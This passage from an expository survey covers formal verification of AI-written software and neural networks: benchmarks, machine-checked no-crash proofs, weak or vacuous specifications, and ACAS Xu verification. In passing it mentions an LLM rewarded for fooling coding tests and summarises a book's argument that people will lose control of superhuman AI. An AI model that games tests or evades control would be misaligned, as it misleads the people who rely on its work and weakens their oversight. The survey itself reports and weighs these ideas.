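Comparisons across a row also need care, because the vericoding benchmark has mostly different problems in each language. Its 82% and 27% may partly reflect differences in the problems. AlgoVeri removes this difficulty by posing the same 77 tasks, with the same requirements, in all three languages. The order of the languages stayed the same, which suggests that the languages themselves account for much of the difference. Dafny and Verus (a tool for Rust) hand most proof steps to a constraint solver, whereas in Lean the model usually has to write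 out the argument. However, according to the presentation from Lean, proofs built on Z3, a leading solver, were too brittle for whole programs, because a minor edit to the code could break them. A Dafny proof also requires trust in the solver, which is a much larger program than Lean's kernel.

Results can differ greatly even on a single benchmark, such as Verina, a set of 189 problems in Lean. According to *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests*, general-purpose models had reached nearly 100% on Verina's tests, but their proof success rate was in single digits. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* lists Verina scores of 100% for the company's own system and 96.8% for Harmonic's rival system, Aristotle.

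The most likely explanation is that the systems were given different tasks. Verina can test code, specification and proof writing separately or in combination, and a prover that starts from correct code only has to write the proof. Specialised provers can also check an attempt in Lean and use the error to revise it, many times over, while a general model may get only one attempt. CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean problems, also requires the model to write a specification equivalent to one it can't see, which most benchmarks leave out.

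A percentage from one of these benchmarks therefore means little unless it is reported with the language, the number of attempts and what the model received at the start. The programs in these benchmarks are all much smaller than the ones AI systems verified in the autumn of 2026.

### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

Fuzzing finds bugs by running a program on huge numbers of random or deliberately odd inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source software. Each library in the project has one or more entry points, small test programs that pass a string of bytes to the library. Each test has an implicit specification that no input should cause a crash, but fuzzing checks this only on the inputs it tries.

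Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, turned these tests into theorems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries and that the work took a few weeks.

Each theorem can be read as a Hoare triple. The precondition is that the input is smaller than 64 MB, and the postcondition is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. More than 2^500,000,000 inputs satisfy the precondition, so fuzzing could not cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

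The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 for each instruction. The proofs are too long for anyone to read, but nobody has to read them if the theorem is the right one and the kernel is sound.

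For comparison, Anthropic points out that verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. That was a different kind of task, because the seL4 proof establishes in detail what the kernel does, while a no-crash theorem would hold even for a library that exited immediately and did nothing.

Attempts at proof also exposed bugs. If some input can crash the program, the theorem is false, and the attempt gets stuck at the step where the code goes wrong. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data, which an attacker can sometimes use to take control. Where Claude had to change the code, the proof applies to the changed version, and other users are protected only once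 they install it.

In at least one case, Claude went beyond crashes and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression library, follows the published standard for the format.

The theorems have narrow conditions. Each concerns a single-threaded program that Anthropic and Theorem compiled for RISC-V, running with a fixed amount of memory in a mathematical model of Linux. RISC-V is an open processor design, relatively easy to model, but most servers and laptops use x86 or ARM processors. A different compiler produces different machine code from the same source, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the copy of libexpat on an ordinary laptop. The theorem also covers only the functions that the entry point calls. The 239 include only the successes, but Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, and has invited others to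 check the material.

### The trusted base and lean-zip

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof about a program to hold for the running system. It includes the proof checker and the specification, and usually a compiler, an operating system and the hardware. A bug in any of these can make the system misbehave even if the proof is valid.

The compression library lean-zip is a good example. Ten AI agents wrote it, as a version of zlib in Lean, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that for any data d smaller than a gigabyte,

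decompress(compress(d)) = d

so that decompression always recovers the original. (Functions that left the data unchanged would satisfy this theorem as well.)

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. A Claude agent received the code without its theorems or documentation, because it might have given up if it knew the code had been proved correct. It launched 16 fuzzers, which made about 106 million runs in 19 hours, and used other tools for finding memory errors. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs elsewhere.

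The more serious bug was in the Lean runtime, ordinary C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + n bytes of memory, where the 24 are for bookkeeping. On a 64-bit machine, the largest possible n is 2^64 − 1, which is also the largest number the machine can hold, so adding 24 makes the result wrap around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size written in it triggered the overflow. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and any Lean program that let an outsider choose the size of an array.

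The second bug was in lean-zip's code for opening ZIP archives, which accepted the size stated in the file without comparing it with the file's actual length. If the stated size was several exabytes, the program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The agents who built lean-zip had proved nothing about the archive code, so the bug violated no theorem.

Neither bug contradicts a proof, because the first was in the trusted base and the second was in code that had no specification. The same article cites a similar result from 2011, when researchers tested CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in the optimisation passes covered by the proof.

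The clean result for the verified code is weaker evidence for the value of proof than it may seem. Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs with no proofs, so an unverified compression library in Lean might have passed the same fuzzing. Fuzzers that look for crashes are also poor at detecting wrong output, which is what the round-trip theorem rules out.

One way to shrink the trusted base is to prove theorems about the machine code that runs. The proof must then account for the compiler and the runtime. A proof about lean-zip at that level would have had to cover the addition that wrapped around, and it could not have succeeded while an outside file could trigger the wraparound. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a main reason for working with x86 machine code, even though x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V.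 The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 have proved how a complete Linux program, including its standard C library, behaves at this level.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) did the same for libsignal, the widely used code behind the Signal messenger's encryption. Its agents proved security properties of the code as compiled for ARM processors, writing about 6.5 million lines of proof. People have to trust only the specification and processor model that the proof rests on, which total about 26,000 lines, or about one for every 250 lines of proof.

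| Project | What the theorems are about | What users must trust besides the proof checker and the hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| lean-zip | Functions in Lean | The round-trip theorem and others like it, Lean's compiler and runtime, the operating system |
| Cryptography through Aeneas | A Lean model of Rust code | The formalised standard, the translation from Rust, the Rust compiler |
| Anthropic and Theorem | RISC-V machine code | The no-crash theorem, the models of RISC-V and Linux |
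| AlphaProof Code | ARM machine code | The security specification, the model of the ARM processor |

The last two rows replace a compiler with a mathematical model of a processor, which people also write and can get wrong. A recent proof of xv6, a small operating system for teaching, uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, one in the formal description of the RISC-V processor that the proof relied on, and one in the tool that translated this description into Lean.

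## Whether the specification says what people wanted

Specification fidelity is the degree to which a formal specification captures what people wanted. People write both the specification and the processor model, and a proof checker can't determine whether either is right. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls validating specifications the central bottleneck for reliable AI-written code, because only the user can settle whether a specification is correct.

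### Four kinds of failure

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, but specifies only that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns the empty list, like the one GenProg produced, provably meets this specification. Requiring the output to contain the same values as the input rules out this program, but still allows one that drops repeated numbers. A complete specification also requires each value to occur as often in the output as in the input.

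The table shows which outputs each version accepts for the input [2, 1, 2].

| Output | In order | In order, same values | In order, same number of each value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [1, 2, 2] (correct) | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| [ ] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1, 2] | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| [1, 1, 2] | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| [2, 1, 2] | rejects | rejects | rejects |

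A verified sorting program can fail its user in four ways:

- **No stated property.** The verifier checks only that the program stops and doesn't crash.
- **A property that is too weak.** The specification requires order and nothing else.
- **A property that copies the code's error.** The program drops repeated numbers by mistake, and a model that reads the code writes a specification in which each value appears once.
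- **A correct property of the wrong model.** The proof is about whole numbers, but the real program sorts floating-point numbers. These include a special "not a number" value that is neither smaller than, larger than nor equal to any other.

A postcondition can also be too strong, but people usually notice because a correct program then fails to verify. A precondition that is too strong is harder to notice, because it excludes inputs and so makes the theorem easier to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an extreme example from a benchmark for tools that translate mathematics into Lean. One tool received the false step "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51", where the right answer is 45, and declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem covers no cases, and Lean accepts a proof of it.

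### Verified programs with nothing to verify

In *Verified but Vacuous* (November 2026), Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce another team's pipeline for verified code, which writes programs in Dafny and then translates them into Python. On the HumanEval problems, Dafny's verifier accepted 1,625 of 1,640 samples, or 99.1%. Of the accepted samples, 94.7% had no postcondition, 3.4% had one that was not tied to a separately defined specification, and 1.9% had one that was.

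For most samples, the verifier had proved little more than that the code was well formed and would stop. The cause is probably the prompt, whose example had test cases instead of a postcondition. Dafny assumes such test cases are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The code was mostly good, since 92.6% of the samples passed HumanEval's ordinary tests, but the proofs provided almost no evidence of that.

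Vempaty and colleagues warn that a specification can fail their check without being empty. The check looks for a postcondition that mentions a function or condition defined in the specification file. A useful postcondition such as "the result equals 2 × x" fails on its own, while a named condition that is always true passes. The 94.7% is therefore better evidence of a problem than the 1.9%.

VCG, Vempaty and colleagues' own pipeline, rejects any component without a tie, but its specifications can still be too weak. In one example, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the named condition requires only a result of at least 0, so a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] meets it. Among the fully verified Rust programs that VCG produced, 124 of 1,080 (11.48%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed on a set of contest problems. Some of these failures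 may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests, and Vempaty and colleagues did not separate the causes.

They also checked the specifications of the 1,316 contest programs that had passed, comparing each precondition with a reference and trying each postcondition on right and wrong outputs. Only 535 of the programs (40.7%) passed this check as well. A program can evidently work even though its proof guarantees much less than its user would assume.

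### Specifications that match faulty code

An LLM that writes a specification for existing code can work from the requirement, the code or both. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (October 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the code is wrong. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 contest problems, and 903 of the programs were faulty. They gave each program and its requirement to three LLMs, with reasoning modes off, and asked for a specification without mentioning whether the program was correct.

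A faulty program should fail verification against a faithful specification, because the program doesn't do what the requirement asks. The table shows how many of the 903 faulty programs passed instead.

| Model | Faulty programs verified | Specification followed the faulty code | Specification too weak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 69 | 36 | 33 |

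These are small shares of 903, but the other specifications were often no better. Many had syntax errors, and others failed verification because they were wrong. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a specification that Wang, Chen and colleagues classed as faithful. They classified each specification by running up to 40 test cases on it, and the results agreed only moderately with human reviewers. This method also left 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications unclassified, so the model's true share of faithful specifications may be higher.

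When a program is correct, copying its code into the specification can make verification easier. In one problem, a rhombus starts as a single cell and grows at each step by every cell that shares a side with it, so it has 1, 5, 13 and then 25 cells. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a postcondition with the same formula, and the verifier proved it immediately. Given the requirement as well, GPT-5.5 defined the count step by step, as the problem does. The verifier then failed to prove that the formula matched the definition, because this takes a proof by induction. But a copied formula would verify even if it were wrong, an error that the step-by-step definition would have exposed.

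Across the three models, specifications written from the code alone verified 22.7% of the time, compared with 18.5% for those written from both the code and the requirement. A pipeline that keeps whichever specification verifies will therefore tend to favour specifications that copy the code. On a subset of 557 programs, asking GPT-5.5 to reason about the code in plain language was a much better way to judge correctness. It accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the faulty ones.

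### Proofs about a different program

Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, describe a benchmark team that asked Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a database that uses a published protocol, Raft, to keep several copies of its data in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the Raft paper's appendix. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In a model of another system, ZooKeeper, old votes remained in a set, whereas the real code overwrites them. Formal models written by leading LLMs scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

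Software that translates code by fixed rules reduces this risk, since correcting a faulty rule prevents the same error in later translations. If the model can run, people can also run both it and the real program on the same random inputs and compare the results, which catches some mismatches with little effort.

### SWE-Proof's 500 issues

Ma and colleagues attached formal specifications to all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. An AI agent wrote each specification with access to the developers' fix and tests. A version of the fix then had to pass verification against the specification, while the old faulty code and most variants of the fix with one small change had to fail. Other LLMs searched for counterexamples.

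In one issue, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires a box that contains every point and whose sides each touch at least one point. Without the second condition, an enormous box would satisfy the specification.

Ma and colleagues then used the hidden tests to measure how often Claude Opus 4.8 resolved the issues. The ranges cover three verifiers.

| What the agent had besides the issue and the code | Issues resolved |
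| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |
| A correct specification in structured plain language | 97.8% |

A correct specification helped the agent a great deal, but one it wrote itself did not help. The plain-language version did at least as well as the formal ones on this measure, so much of the gain probably came from knowing what the fix had to do.

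Ma and colleagues argue that the formal version is still better, because hidden tests miss errors. They had an LLM search for inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. This reduced the score from 85.0% to 58.2% for agents given nothing extra, and from 97.8% to 80.0% for agents given the plain-language specification. Agents given a formal specification lost only about one point when they also had to prove their code correct, but a proof is a different check and can't detect differences outside the specification. Ma and colleagues are too dismissive of the plain-language specification, which raised the score under the LLM search by almost 22 points.

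When the agent had to write specifications from the issue and the code alone, between 46.0% and 61.4% of its specifications passed an audit by three LLMs. The usual problem, found in 37% to 52% of cases, was that the specification left out some of the functions that the fix had to get right. When a specification did cover a function, the auditors rarely found that a faulty version of that function could satisfy it.

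### Is a full specification just another program?

An old objection to formal verification is that a complete specification, like a program, has to define what happens in every case. Writing one would then move the programming, along with its bugs, into a less familiar language. Gulwani and colleagues support this view when they remark that complete specifications often proved as complicated as the program.

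A specification can be simpler than the program that meets it. The specification for sorting has two short conditions: the output must be in order, and it must be a rearrangement of the input. These stay the same however intricate the sorting method becomes, because they describe how the output relates to the input, not how to produce it.

For a compiler, the main requirement also fits in a sentence: the compiled program may behave only in ways that the source program permits. But making that precise takes formal definitions of the source language and the machine's instructions, which are long and can contain mistakes. The objection is partly right here, although the definitions don't grow when the compiler gains a new optimisation, and other projects can reuse them. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that CompCert and seL4 had bugs despite extensive peer review.

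The objection is strongest for user interfaces. Keles argues that software close to its users has no single notion of correctness, because much depends on taste and demand. A full specification of a screen would have to define its layout, wording and timing, so it would amount to the design itself. People can still state useful properties, for example that "undo" restores the document exactly, or that no payment goes out before the user confirms it.

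*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) used 60 verified C programs that averaged 43 lines of code and 81 lines of specification. Much of the specification text only helps the verifier find a proof, so these lengths support the objection less than they seem to. For example, one 16-line function that adds an item to the end of a linked list needs 34 lines of supporting annotations, but its precondition and postcondition take one line each.

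Those two lines are short partly because they require so little. The function must receive a well-formed list and return one, so a function that returned the list unchanged would also qualify. Such partial properties can still be useful. Lahiri reports that LLM-written postconditions caught one in eight bugs in a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. The no-crash theorems for open-source libraries are also partial, and attempts to prove them exposed hundreds of errors. Keles recommends that people name the proved properties instead of calling software "formally verified".

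In some fields the specification is the program, and this does no harm. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which AI agents turn the written standard for a network message into a description in a small special-purpose language. A verified tool then generates the code that reads the messages. People only have to get the description right, and the generated code is free of memory errors. 3DGen has covered 20 standard formats.

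### Good and bad outputs

A specification should accept right outputs and reject wrong ones, and people can test this before any program exists, as in the sorting table. In Lahiri's example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but an automated check with altered outputs showed that the empty list always satisfies it. The specification also needed to require that every common element appear in the result.

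In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such checks catch. They generated 13,716 files for 762 tasks, each with a program, a specification and a proof. Sample inputs and outputs exposed problems in 23.6% of the files that the verifier had accepted. Of the files that passed this check, the verifier could prove the specification equivalent to the reference in only 63.2%. Some of the others may be equivalent too, since a failed proof attempt doesn't establish a difference. Still, a finite set of outputs can miss errors, as a test suite can.

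The references can also be wrong. Wang, Jiang and colleagues selected 61 of the 762 references for review and found likely defects in 36. After one of these was repaired, 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed against it were equivalent to the repaired version.

Asking an LLM to judge a specification takes less work but is less reliable. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), the judge accepted 49 of 191 specifications that concrete test cases had shown to be wrong. It also rejected 26 of the 336 that the test cases supported.

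The expected outputs need a trustworthy source. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) warns that extracting a specification from the program would base the check on code that may be faulty.

### Questions and independent authors

People who can't read a formula can often judge an example. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped to develop, generates several programs from a request and, like FlashFill, asks the user about inputs for which the programs give different outputs. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A "no" eliminates every program that keeps repeats. In a study of 15 professional developers working on small benchmark problems, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

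Asking open-ended questions has had mixed results. In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) let an LLM ask up to three or up to ten questions before another LLM call wrote a Lean specification. In the best case, the share of correct specifications on 189 tasks rose by 6.3 percentage points to 65.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played every role, the share fell. An LLM that had the reference solution answered the questions, whereas real users may not have decided what they want.

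Another safeguard is to have one author write the specification and a different one write the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried a weak version, in which the same model worked out the expected behaviour from the requirement alone before seeing the code. The number of faithful specifications for faulty programs rose only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. Repeated revision with feedback from the verifier and an LLM judge raised it to 799, although GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with revision.

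In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) use an independent agent to look for gaps in specifications. Their system at Meta reads a programmer's conversation with a coding agent and the resulting code, then writes a plain-language specification. A second agent, which sees neither the conversation nor the code, rebuilds the change from the specification. On 72 real projects, the rebuilt code scored an average of 5.06 out of 6 for agreement with the original, and 5.74 after the system revised the specifications. The specifications were on average 5.6 times shorter than the code changes.

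The rebuilding test is good at exposing missing details. In one case, a developer's summary omitted the difference between a failed read and a failed deletion, and the rebuilt program confused the two. But the specification's author has seen the original code, so a mistake the programmer overlooked can carry over into the specification and the rebuilt program, and go unnoticed when the two programs are compared.

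### Keeping the reviewed part small

People have to read a specification to check it, so it helps to keep it short. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean framework for quantum algorithms designed around this idea. A "problem" sets out the permitted inputs, what counts as success and the limits on resources. An "execution model" fixes the basic operations and how to count them. People review these two parts, while AI agents write the algorithm and prove that it solves the problem.

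In Lean-QuantumAlg, the proof has to show that a single run of the algorithm meets every requirement, and the gate count has to come from the circuit itself. For example, three CNOT gates, which are basic two-qubit operations, are enough to exchange two qubits. Without these rules, an agent could prove that a circuit makes the exchange and then "prove" its gate count by showing that 3 = 1 + 1 + 1, without connecting that sum to the circuit.

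AI agents have used the framework to prove nine known algorithms correct. The table lists five of them. The line counts in the last two columns are calculated from the percentages Zhang and colleagues report.

| Algorithm | Lines of imported source | To review if the framework is already audited | To review otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deutsch–Jozsa | 25,858 | 0.17% (about 44 lines) | 11.86% (about 3,070) |
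| Grover search | 37,742 | 0.21% (about 79) | 8.38% (about 3,160) |
| Discrete logarithm | 82,505 | 0.72% (about 590) | 6.24% (about 5,150) |
| Attack on RSA-2048 encryption | 192,975 | 0.43% (about 830) | 2.29% (about 4,420) |
| Attack on P-256 encryption | 309,481 | 0.09% (about 280) | 1.41% (about 4,360) |

The share is below 1% for all nine once somebody has audited the shared framework. The line counts are more informative than the percentages, because the total includes proofs and library code that the final theorem doesn't use. A reviewer can realistically read a few hundred lines carefully, and the few thousand lines of shared definitions need an audit only once. Reviewers also have to trust Lean and its mathematics library.

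Zhang and colleagues point out that a line count doesn't measure how hard the lines are to understand. A reviewer has to notice if the problem permits too few inputs, accepts too weak a result or sets too generous a limit on resources, since each makes the theorem easier to prove. The theorem for the phase estimation algorithm guarantees nothing when the requested precision is zero bits, because no input then meets the precondition. This is harmless because nobody needs a zero-bit answer, but Lean would also accept the proof if the precondition excluded every input at a precision that people do use.

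## When the program found is a neural network

Training a neural network also finds a program, in the form of a list of numbers. A reviewer can look up what each line of a Lean specification means, but the training data rarely amounts to a specification that anyone could prove the network meets.

### Gradient descent as program search

A very small network can return the larger of two numbers. It needs one rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The larger number is y plus any amount by which x exceeds it:

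max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

Suppose the network computes y + w × ReLU(x − y), and training has to find the right value of w. The weight w starts at 0, and the only training example is x = 3, y = 1. The output is then 1 + 2w and should be 3, so the squared error is (2w − 2)², whose slope is 8w − 8. Each step of gradient descent here subtracts a tenth of the slope from w.

| Step | w | Output for (3, 1) | Output for (1000, 0) |
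| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 800 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 2.92 | 960 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 2.984 | 992 |

A real network has millions or billions of weights, and each step adjusts all of them at once.

As in other program searches, the examples may not determine a single answer. With x = 1 and y = 3, the ReLU gives 0 whatever w is, so a dataset in which y is always larger than x would leave w undetermined, just as untested rows of a truth table leave their outputs undetermined.

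Gradient descent has an advantage over enumeration because the slope shows which small change would reduce the error. But training stops when the average error is low enough, so it can accept a program that is only approximately correct. CEGIS would reject w = 0.992 because the output must equal one of the inputs. In the table, an error of 0.016 on the training example becomes an error of 8 on larger numbers.

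Repairing a network by training it on a counterexample can also change its answers to other inputs, because it uses the same weights for many inputs. Similarly, rewarding an LLM for fooling a coding test can change its behavior on other tasks, because training changes weights that the model also uses for those tasks. By contrast, when GenProg found an exploit, the exploit stayed in that candidate program and its descendants.

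A network is easier to analyse than ordinary code in one respect. *Software 2.0* points out that a typical network performs the same number of operations on every pass, so it can't get stuck in a loop. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm that decides questions about a single pass.

### Grown, not crafted

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the way people make AI systems is itself dangerous. They describe such systems as "grown, not crafted", as quoted in Lawfare. Engineers understand the training procedure but not the numbers it produces, so they can't tell from those numbers what the finished system will pursue. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book concludes that, by default, people who build superhuman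 AI will lose control of it.

The phrase is accurate as a description, since nobody chooses the individual weights of a large model, but we can't infer much from it about how much control people have. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the rewards, and they can test the result and train it again. Dog breeders got fairly predictable dogs even though they didn't understand genetics for most of their history. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that breeders were able to fail many times and try again, while people who build a system more capable than themselves might not get a second attempt.

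Large hand-written programs, like large neural networks, are too big for any one person to understand. But a programmer can usually trace a program's wrong output to particular lines, while a large network's wrong output may not come from any small group of weights.

The argument from "nobody understands the weights" to "everyone dies" needs several more premises, about what goals the system will have, what tests will miss and how powerful the system will be. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Collier complains of "premises that aren't fully explained". In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to the book's evidence. They aren't neutral, since by their own account critics say their work will destroy the world, but it is still fair for them to ask for evidence.

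### The ACAS Xu networks

People can prove some properties of a neural network from its weights. The best-known case is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware to hold, so engineers replaced the table with 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

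Each network has 300 ReLUs. It takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading and the two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks. One is that if an intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. In formal terms, "strong right" must have the lowest score for every input in this region:

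- distance between 250 and 400 feet
- angle to the intruder between 0.2 and 0.4 radians to the left
- relative heading between −3.141592 and −3.136592 radians, so almost exactly opposite
- own speed between 100 and 400 feet per second, and the intruder's between 0 and 400

A proof of this also rules out any advice to turn left there. The region contains infinitely many points, so testing can't cover it.

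The proof splits each ReLU into two cases. One example is the claim that the small network y + ReLU(x − y) never returns less than x. If x − y is positive, the unit is active and the output is y + (x − y), which is x. If not, the unit is inactive and the output is y, which is at least x. Each case needs only linear algebra, but with 300 units there are up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, avoids checking most combinations of active and inactive units. It searches for an input that violates the property, and temporarily lets some units have outputs that don't match their inputs. It repairs these mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases, active and inactive, only after repairing that unit five times. Each split also narrows the possible values of other units. Often, once Reluplex had split about 10% of the units, each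 remaining unit had only one possible state.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time | Splits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near intruder from the left: strong right | 1 | holds | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds on all | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit | 45 | holds on 41, no answer on 4 | 4.6 days | 1,522,384 |
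| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | fails | 11.1 hours | 116,697 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – | – |

The failure was a real fault. Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and the remedy was to retrain the network. Another property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but there the property itself was wrong. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, which later turned out to be acceptable.

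Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete by turning any 3-SAT problem into a question about a network. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so a single unit can represent an "or" condition. The 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 removes a standard reason for thinking that the worst case must take exponential time, though it doesn't by itself provide a faster verifier.

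These proofs are also less reliable than proofs in Lean. Reluplex uses ordinary computer arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues admit that its safeguards against rounding errors are not a guarantee.

### What verifiers could handle by 2026

Three tools can now answer all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds each, including the one about strong turns that Reluplex couldn't answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report this in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, after running 13 tools on standard cloud computers.

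*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner was α,β-CROWN, which had also won the year before. This verifier calculates the range of values each unit can take and splits cases only where the ranges leave the answer open. In the small network, if x is between 0 and 1 and y is between 2 and 3, x − y is always negative, so the unit is inactive for every such input and no split is needed.

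| Networks | Parameters | What the property covers | Solved by the best tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | A region of flight conditions | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box around variants of a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to an image | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all of an image's pixels | 18 of 18 |

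The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, since the winner handled the largest network in the table easily. The size of the input region matters a great deal. For one ACAS Xu network and one starting point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advice stays the same when the inputs change by up to 0.01, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One such network, which classifies small photographs, got 83.54% of test images right. For 66.04% of the images, the winning tool could prove that the network's answer was right and would stay the same if the image changed slightly. Another network, trained for changes four times as large, got 57.19% right, with proofs for 35.49%.

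The competition also included transformers, the type of network behind LLMs. The team that proposed the benchmark devoted to them shrank its image classifiers to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters to make verification feasible. Another benchmark that included transformers had networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. Many LLMs have hundreds of billions of parameters. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies two methods that LLM developers use to spread a model over many processors, which may help with verifying larger networks.

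The verifiers themselves make mistakes. NeuralSAT finished fourth, but 94 of its answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Vibecheck came second, and Ladner and colleagues list no such errors for it, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Without a small trusted checker like Lean's kernel, users have to trust the whole tool. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that another program can check.

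### Why "be helpful" has no formula

"No advice to turn left here" can be stated formally because "here" is a set of ranges for five inputs and "no advice to turn left" is a comparison between scores. "Be helpful" has no such ranges or comparison. Its inputs are all the requests that people might make, and whether an answer helps depends on facts outside the network, such as what the user already knows and what happens when they follow the advice.

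A developer could train a second network to score an assistant's answers for helpfulness, and try to prove that the answers always score above 0.9. The theorem would be about the second network's scores, so if that network overrates confident answers, an assistant that is confidently wrong could satisfy it.

The sentence classifiers in the competition show how much of language formal properties can currently cover. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers every point in a box around the numbers for several variants of the sentence. The proof does not cover the language model, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside the box.

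Checking a whole LLM on every possible input is infeasible, even for a property that people can state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only run the model may, in the worst case, have to try them all. Practical verification therefore needs a set of inputs with a compact description, such as all the sentences that a particular grammar generates. An alternative is to limit how sharply the model's output can change with its input, across all inputs, but the paper reports that training under such limits has reduced accuracy and produced only weak guarantees.

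### Networks that search for themselves

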